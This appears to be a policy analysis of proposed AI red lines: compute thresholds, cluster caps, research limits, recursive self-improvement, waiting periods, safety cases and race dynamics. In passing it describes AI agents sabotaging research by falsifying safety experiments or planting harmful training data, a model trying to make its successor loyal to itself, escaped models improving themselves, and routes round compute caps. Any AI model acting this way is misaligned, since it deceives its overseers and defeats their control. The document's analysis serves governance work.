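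The ban's threshold is deliberately below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they consider a threshold that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits were so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships. Their draft is less strict in one respect, since companies could keep running the models they already have. It also allows exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Exemptions would help with the harmless weather model that a plain cap would stop, but officials would have to decide which projects are safe, so part of the rule would become a standard again.

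Laws already in force set higher thresholds, and crossing them has milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. METR's *Notes* list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the rules for frontier developers. A company that crosses the European or Californian threshold takes on extra duties but may continue training. The 70-billion-weight model that Scher and colleagues would forbid is too small to trigger those duties in either place. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent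 technical way to check them.

Scholefield and colleagues report that other treaty proposals set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. People who broadly agree about the danger therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand on where regulation should start.

### Why the draft also limits the size of a cluster

Any computer will reach 10²⁴ operations if it runs for long enough. A limit on total operations therefore needs a second limit, on how fast people can compute without being monitored. Scher and colleagues would require every connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which are data-centre chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

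In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its nominal speed, so 16 of them manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵. For the two thresholds, this gives

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days.

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could thus pass the lower threshold in under three weeks, but would need five years of uninterrupted training to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about their own cap because they assume that the owner uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, and achieves half the chips' nominal speed. Under these assumptions, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A patient rogue actor might well accept a two-year wait.

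The limit on retraining is even weaker. The same 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in ten weeks under the less optimistic assumptions. A rogue actor who started from a powerful open-weight model could therefore break that limit fairly quickly without owning more chips than allowed.

A lower cap would close some of these gaps, and the draft mentions 8 chips as a possible revision. But it also says that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and it aims to leave hobbyists alone. The cap does adjust for faster chips as they are released, because it counts capacity in H100-equivalents. A new chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four of the sixteen allowed.

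### How fast the line erodes

None of these figures account for improvements in algorithms and training data, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year.

If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a hundredfold fall takes

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r

years. A factor of one hundred is what separates the draft's two thresholds. Once the requirement has fallen that far, a run that needs nobody's approval produces a model as able as one from a forbidden run today, and 16 chips can complete it in 18 days.

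The low estimate of 3-fold a year, which Scher and colleagues use, is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a theoretical model with data from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which show how the length of the tasks a model can complete grows with its training compute, and gets about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach that level and measures how quickly that amount falls. The median is 16-fold, and a weighted average is 60-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects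 data on AI trends, surveys the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

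None of these numbers is reliable. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks stop being useful after a year or two, and some of the trends are based on only a few models. One such trend implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. The 60-fold figure depends on weights that its author chose by judgement, and he or she expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The figure also comes from the institute that wrote the draft agreement and wants limits on research, and a fast fall supports the case for those limits. Epoch AI has less at stake, but its 80% range is still wide, from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its tenfold guess is probably the best one to plan with.

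The erosion might slow once a ban was in force, because some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from companies training ever larger models, which the treaty would stop. But those experiments were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers extrapolated the result across five orders of magnitude. Better data might also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability under a cap.

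Delay matters in any case. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP for the algorithms of mid-2025, about a year and a half ago. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a training run of that size now achieves as much as about thirty such runs did then. Even at the threefold rate, it achieves as much as five did.

### Reasoning, distillation and distributed training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more. The draft counts the compute used to train a model to do this, but not the compute the model uses to reason at run time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A threshold based on pretraining would have treated the newer model as less dangerous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*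 (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models. Barnett points out that the gap may be smaller than it looks, because if a model has to reason on thousands of chips before it becomes dangerous, only clusters already under monitoring could run it that way.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's abilities and used 3% of its training compute. If someone could do the same with the 70-billion-weight model, training the copy would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the banned level. 16 unmonitored chips would finish in about eleven months. The saving may be smaller for modern models, and distillation alone would not normally produce a model better than the best existing one, because the copy depends on the original.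 Distillation therefore does more to spread existing abilities to rogue actors than to create new ones. If a treaty came into force today, rogue actors would already have many models to copy.

Developers could use distributed training to get around the cap on clusters. Ten owners with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, instead of the five years one owner would need, if they lost no time exchanging results. The draft forbids this because it treats chips networked to do a job together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to fit a large model at each site. But inspectors could hardly detect a violation, and better methods for training over ordinary connections would make the rule easier to break.

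### The case against compute thresholds

A compute threshold works only if more compute means more ability and more ability means more danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the first assumption in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Scholefield and colleagues summarise the argument, the scaling laws that connect compute with ability are regularities in past results, not laws of nature, so a regulator cannot rely on them to hold. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pretraining compute or also compute used in later training and at run time. The second assumption fails for small specialised models, such as one trained to design viruses.

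Much of this is right, and few defenders of thresholds deny it. They usually reply that governments can revise the number. One proposal in the review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so, and another calls for a revision every couple of months. Under the draft agreement, officials could change a threshold overnight in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the leading states confirmed it.

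Europe's threshold, which triggers duties, is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and because companies keep training larger ones, experts have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban is meant to keep a certain level of ability out of reach, so governments would have to lower its threshold and shrink the permitted clusters as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the cap of 16 H100s would drop to 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two. If it fell tenfold each year, the cap after two years would be about a sixth of one H100, roughly what a high-end gaming card delivers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they regard trying to do so as morally undesirable. Revision can therefore keep a ban working for a few years at most, unless something slows the improvement in algorithms.

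Another reply is that compute only has to serve as a first filter, which regulators use to decide which models to test properly. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of this kind, with audits above the threshold and the power to pause a project whose risks are unacceptable. This is a convincing defence of the European and Californian laws, because a false alarm means some paperwork for the developer and the tests can correct it. It is a weaker defence of a ban, because nobody can test a model that the treaty forbids anyone to train, and dangerous small models fall below the threshold and go unexamined. The tests also miss a good deal.

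Regulators could also measure something other than compute, but the number of weights and the amount of data are harder to monitor, and there is no agreed measure of data quality. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposes that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit applies however much compute the training uses, so more efficient algorithms cannot weaken it the way they weaken a compute limit. Developers track perplexity throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who calls it "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains drive so much of the progress.

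But perplexity misses reasoning, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare unless the companies use the same test data and divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft could publish a comparable score for its MAI-2 model only because OpenAI gave it access to the test set. Rivals would also find a treaty based on perplexity harder to verify, because inspectors would need access to the model, whereas a large data centre is visible from outside. Perplexity would work better as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

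### Limits on research and what they would cost

The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress by law. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that a long halt requires it. AI systems become more capable through both more compute and better algorithms, so a treaty that limits only compute would still allow them to improve. Even if the average rate of algorithmic progress were tolerable, a single discovery could make the thresholds obsolete without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips or none.

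The draft would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper
- methods for training across scattered clusters or otherwise evading the thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each activity as either "controlled" research, which scientists could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited" research. States would have to prevent prohibited research and refrain from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

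Whether limits on research are necessary depends on how long the halt has to last. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would need some for any halt of more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if the slower estimates are right. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then one year into the treaty 16 chips would still take about 20 months to match a training run of the size banned today. If it falls tenfold, they would take only six months. A halt of about a year might therefore work with thresholds alone, but the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind would not.

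The limits would considerably reduce scientific freedom. The authors hope for negligible damage outside AI, but they concede that the limits might have to be "somewhat broad" within it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that some 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Many of these people work on making models better or cheaper, and they would have to stop, change subject or submit to monitoring. Governments might also interview them and track where they work. University groups would suffer in particular because cheaper training lets them study models they could not otherwise afford.

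Even researchers who wanted to respect the boundary would find it hard to. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, which looks like the kind of application the draft leaves free. Nobody could have known then that almost every general-purpose model would use the same design. Facing penalties, a cautious scientist would avoid anything close to a forbidden subject. Safety research would suffer too. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so officials might have classed it as either permitted or forbidden.

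The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The case that might have decided it was against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped it. The United States also treated cryptography as a munition for export purposes until 1996. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to forgo a short list of dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The AI limits would instead cover greater efficiency, a general aim that nearly everyone in the field pursues, and much of the knowledge is already public.

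All of these limits are aimed at human researchers, and Barnett notes that they would accomplish far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had been a year earlier. METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

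## Drawing the line at AI that builds its successors

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a company uses its AI models to build more capable ones, which then help build the next. Many researchers see this loop as the most important place for a red line because it would make every other danger arrive sooner. "It just speeds up other threat models," one of them told Field, Douglas and Krueger for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

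Models could also improve faster than developers can test safeguards or governments can respond, a problem that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls adaptation lag. At the time, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the ones that companies used internally. A company could therefore have built several generations of models before any government saw the first.

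Clymer and colleagues describe two more dangers of having AI build its successors. A stolen or escaped model could keep improving itself, so a thief would not need a team of researchers. AI agents that do the research could also sabotage it, for example by falsifying a safety experiment or secretly adding training data that gives the next model dangerous goals.

Sceptics doubt that the loop would run so fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, whereas two research teams may make the same discovery. A limited supply of chips could also slow progress, since even automated researchers need them to run experiments. But lawmakers would have trouble keeping up even without a runaway loop. If AI only doubles the pace of progress, as METR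 estimates it roughly has at Anthropic, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after four years' worth of progress at the old pace.

### From data filters to full automation

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's description of the two ends of the range of automated AI research. At one end, models write code that filters training data or makes the arithmetic on a company's chips more efficient, which Anthropic and its competitors have had them do for years. At the other end, which Amodei calls full RSI, a model builds its successor and the successor builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Seventeen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected broadly the same path between the two, in which AI would first help people program faster, then carry out parts of a project while people set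 the direction, and finally run whole research cycles itself.

In late 2026 the leading laboratories are partway to AI that builds its successors. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research may not have sped up as much as code output, and METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is probably the better guide. Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has made automated researchers one of the company's main goals.

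No company has reached full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Amodei thinks AI cannot yet manage full RSI but may be able to in the near future, and that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks it could happen as early as 2027. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

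The range has no obvious gap in which to put a line. Clymer and colleagues suggest two thresholds. A laboratory reaches the lower one when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The higher one has four parts:

- AI agents can bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year.
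- "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The agents need less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training at the time.
- They need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

Clymer and colleagues meant these thresholds to aid discussion, not to trigger action. They would make poor triggers because a company can only guess how productive it would be without its agents, and outsiders know even less. The higher threshold would be an even worse trigger, because the only direct test would be to let the agents try.

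### Requiring human approval

The Beijing statement draws a line against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. An inspector would check whether a person approved each improvement. The statement does not specify who that person should be, so in practice the laboratory's own staff would decide.

Nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who signs off on a training run that thousands of agents designed has explicitly approved it, even without understanding it. An engineer who asks an agent to make the next model better has arguably approved everything the agent then does. Approval also involves less scrutiny as automation advances. If engineers ship eight times as much code and review it for the same number of hours, each line gets an eighth of the review time.

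Two of the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues recommend would make approval more meaningful. The first is that developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. The second is that they should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, such as for unauthorised training runs. An auditor could check both by asking staff to explain how the company trained a model and to account for its chips. The other two safeguards are prompt disclosure of catastrophic risks to the home government and security strong enough to stop thieves or the AI systems themselves from taking the software. In April 2025 the group warned that most such practices need more than two years of preparation, so a laboratory that started immediately would finish in spring 2027 at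 the earliest.

Even with these additions, the approval requirement remains a standard, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company had met it. It does, however, come closest to addressing people's fear of losing human control over the process.

### Making new models wait

Amodei's proposal restricts research by time rather than by who approved it. For a fixed period after completing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. As worded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), this version applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and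 covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so safety research can start at once.

An inspector would need to know when training ended and which model did which research, but nobody would have to estimate how dangerous the model is. Unlike a cap on training compute, the limit doesn't weaken as algorithms become more efficient, and it matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build one model, six for the next and three for the one after that, and the time keeps halving. Any number of generations would then fit into 24 months. If the laboratory had to stop all research for 90 days after each model, however, generations would be at least 90 days apart.

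Real laboratories would lose less time, because they would keep working with the previous model while they waited. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international slowdown, and has used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the delay.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
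|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The later milestone slips further, presumably because each delayed generation holds up the ones after it. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. The estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for the shorter period assumes that the laboratory follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's other delay, a six-week postponement of its next pretraining run, has an effect of only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

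The results depend on a model in which AI greatly accelerates AI research. If Trammell is right about duplicated work, there is less acceleration to delay, so the rule has smaller benefits and drawbacks. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since people who doubt that RSI will be rapid have little reason to oppose the rule.

Critics of the 14-day period consider it far too short. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid RSI from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then cause a total delay of 84 days, and only if all other research stopped. Two weeks is also little time to act on a warning. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had more than a month to act on the message board it had noticed, and that was not enough. Lifland wants a longer wait than Amodei does, and in August the AI Futures Project's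 *How to pace the US frontier* suggested nine months.

The waiting period could be difficult to enforce. Developers update models continually, and one AI Futures Project reader objected that it would be hard to determine when training ends. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The exemption for safety research is another weak point, because much research improves both safety and capability. Auditors would have to read records of what the agents did and decide whether it counted as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it.

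During a long wait, companies could sell a new model to the public before using it in their own research, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. But if a company kept the model to itself, capabilities could build up without any feedback from real use, as the same reader pointed out. The agency that extends the wait would also hold considerable power over the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials in charge of it, Freedom Bunker reports.

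### Capping the compute for research

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on research compute covers everything a company does to improve its models, including small experiments and running AI researchers. Under the AI Futures Project's version, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would set these shares, inspectors would measure chip time by purpose, and auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares.

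Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal has companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The group would start with a share of about 5% while it worked out the details. However, companies would be reluctant to test safety methods on their best systems if the published code might reveal how those systems work.

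Companies could get around the cap through their customers. A friendly firm could buy computing time, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data, but auditors would have to enforce that too. A fixed percentage also allows more chips as a company grows. A 5% cap allows 50,000 chips at a company with a million, and 100,000 if the company doubles its fleet. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

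It is uncertain how much such a cap would slow AI down. In the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that better algorithms come from more experimental compute, and it rules out a runaway loop driven by software alone, which is the case that most worries supporters of this line. Others want to cap the rate of progress itself. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that humans could keep control of AI only with something like this, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce such a cap, according to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*.

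In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, a nine-month waiting period allows faster progress than the compute shares while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. That counts in favour of waiting, because stronger models are more dangerous. But the shares are easier to audit, because nobody has to classify each thing an agent does.

### The dispute over safety cases

All of these limits slow research regardless of whether a particular model is safe. Amodei would also block companies from training or deploying a model that reaches certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In practice, a developer would probably have to present a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case sets out the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the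 conditions under which the arguments hold.

Lifland thinks that caps on research compute are more promising for now. The AI Futures Project had already described the weaknesses of safety cases in August. Outside assessors would have to put a number on a risk that nobody yet knows how to calculate, while companies pressed them for a low one. An assessment that covers only the near future would overlook some longer-term harms, such as rivals learning from a stolen model, and would give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor's judgement was biased, whereas breaches of a compute share are more clear-cut.

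The group's example shows how much would depend on the assessors. The group imagines that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful assessment could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three frontier companies could then each run a risk of roughly 1% per month, and together they would reach 40% after about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours. If an assessor wrote 1% when the truth was 3%, a company would run three times the intended risk, and current methods can't distinguish 1% from 3%.

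Defenders answer that a safety case can adapt. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system, so the approach will remain useful even if AI changes rapidly. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this, and in August called a well-run version ideal. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a safety case would require the company to withdraw the model until it had a remedy, whereas a compute cap would let the company keep using it, only more slowly.

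Both sides could accept the sequence the group proposed in August, with simple limits first and risk assessments once competent assessors exist. For now, simple limits are the better choice, because a safety case would rely on the same tests that tend to make models look safer than they are.

### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify other risks. Another, given in 17, was that people would fail to keep up. Six participants feared that whoever automated AI research first would gain a lasting hold on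 power.

Most participants also saw obstacles. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of compute. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

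People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would need new breakthroughs. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff said past doubts had often proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors and tend to attract believers.

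Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. The paper's summary puts the number at 17 of 25, while its results section puts it at half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Outsiders might therefore not see the models a red line would apply to.

Participants were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. In the interviews, a red line meant a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so most of the discussion was about tripwires rather than outright bans. Participants raised three main objections.

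One was that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway process people fear, as a forecaster put it. Two of the proposals described above support this. The human approval proposal is closely related to the danger but vague, while the 14-day proposal is exact but has no particular connection to the moment humans lose control. A former company researcher still saw some merit in crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

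Participants also worried that a line that comes too early would hold back useful work and one that comes too late would be useless. One company researcher expected any threshold chosen in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. This is a strong objection to a ban at a fixed capability, but a weaker one to a short waiting period, which does a company little harm if it comes too early and which an agency can lengthen.

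The remaining objection was that the line would be hard to enforce. Another company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Self-improvement is also hard to define, since ordinary software tools make AI development more efficient too. Placing auditors inside a few large companies could make much of the surveillance unnecessary, but this would not work on a laboratory that refused to admit them.

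The study is better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how many experts hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the progress described above, so some doubters may have changed their minds since.

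### Transparency instead of a line

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They and others suggested that companies should have to report how far they have automated their research and should let outsiders see more of the models they use internally. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from a similar position. In its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures that would have few downsides if automated research proves harmless. They want the government to specify in advance when such research is likely to become severely risky, and then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safer uses. The institute also wants at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that would advise officials on these matters.

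Transparency avoids the objection about timing, since reporting does not stop anyone from doing useful work. The other measures also depend on it. An agency cannot enforce a waiting period without knowing which models a company uses in research, or a compute cap without knowing where the chips are being used.

But a company can shape what it reports. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy. The decision to stop also remains with the company, whose competitors may be only weeks behind, or with a government that has to act before the next generation is finished. A waiting period would at least give officials time to read a report on a new model before the company used that model to develop its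 successor.

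## How researchers and companies bind themselves

A company that stops at a red line while its competitors carry on may lose customers, investors and staff without making anyone safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither defected. If laboratories are in that position, their promises to hold back are unreliable, because each would gain by breaking its own. They might instead be in an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does and defects only for fear that the other will.

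### When holding back pays

Suppose that two equally advanced laboratories, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each gains 6 if both hold back and 4 if both race. A laboratory that races alone gains 10, and the other gets nothing. If either of them races, however, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out these gains and costs each laboratory a further amount L. The percentage comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who use it in a model of two rival states and base it on surveys of AI researchers. The other numbers are only illustrations. A laboratory that races alone can then expect

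0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × L

and the other outcomes follow in the same way.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if L = 10 | A's payoff if L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 7 | 2.5 |
| Holds back | Races | −1.5 | −6 |
| Races | Races | 1.9 | −2.6 |

If a catastrophe would mean a loss (L) of 10, as much as a laboratory can win by racing alone, laboratories A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (7 against 6) or races (1.9 against −1.5). The same is true for B, so both race and each ends up with 1.9 instead of 6. Once L exceeds about 17, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. At a loss of 40, for example, A does better by holding back if B does (6 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if B races, because B creates the danger whatever A does. This assumes that a second racer adds no further risk.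 If it added a lot, A might hold back even if B raced.

A laboratory's decision to race depends as much on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is as on how much damage it expects. With L at 40, racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 8%. With L at 10, the chance must exceed 20%. Lowering the payoff from racing alone from 10 to 7 would also remove either laboratory's reason to break a mutual promise, even with L at zero. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern between states, and add that rivals are most tempted to race when they are almost level, as the leading laboratories often are.

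*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. A superintelligence worth racing for would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so it would also be powerful enough to destroy its owner if it escaped control. The argument applies only partly to companies. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, which limits the loss a company takes into account, while its staff would suffer a catastrophe like everyone else. That may be one reason why people at the laboratories keep asking for limits that their employers will not adopt alone.

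Even in an assurance game, A has to trust B. With L at 40, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 49% chance that B will. If A had five rivals and any one of them could cause the same harm by racing, each would have to be about 87% likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest building this confidence through verification or a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does. They regard a public statement as a relatively weak promise, since whoever breaks it mainly risks their reputation.

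### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have postponed experiments in response to little more than a public statement. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. The scientists feared that such bacteria might escape and make people ill. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories respected it.

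In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with graded rules. Riskier experiments required stricter containment, and some required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as the accidents people had feared did not happen.

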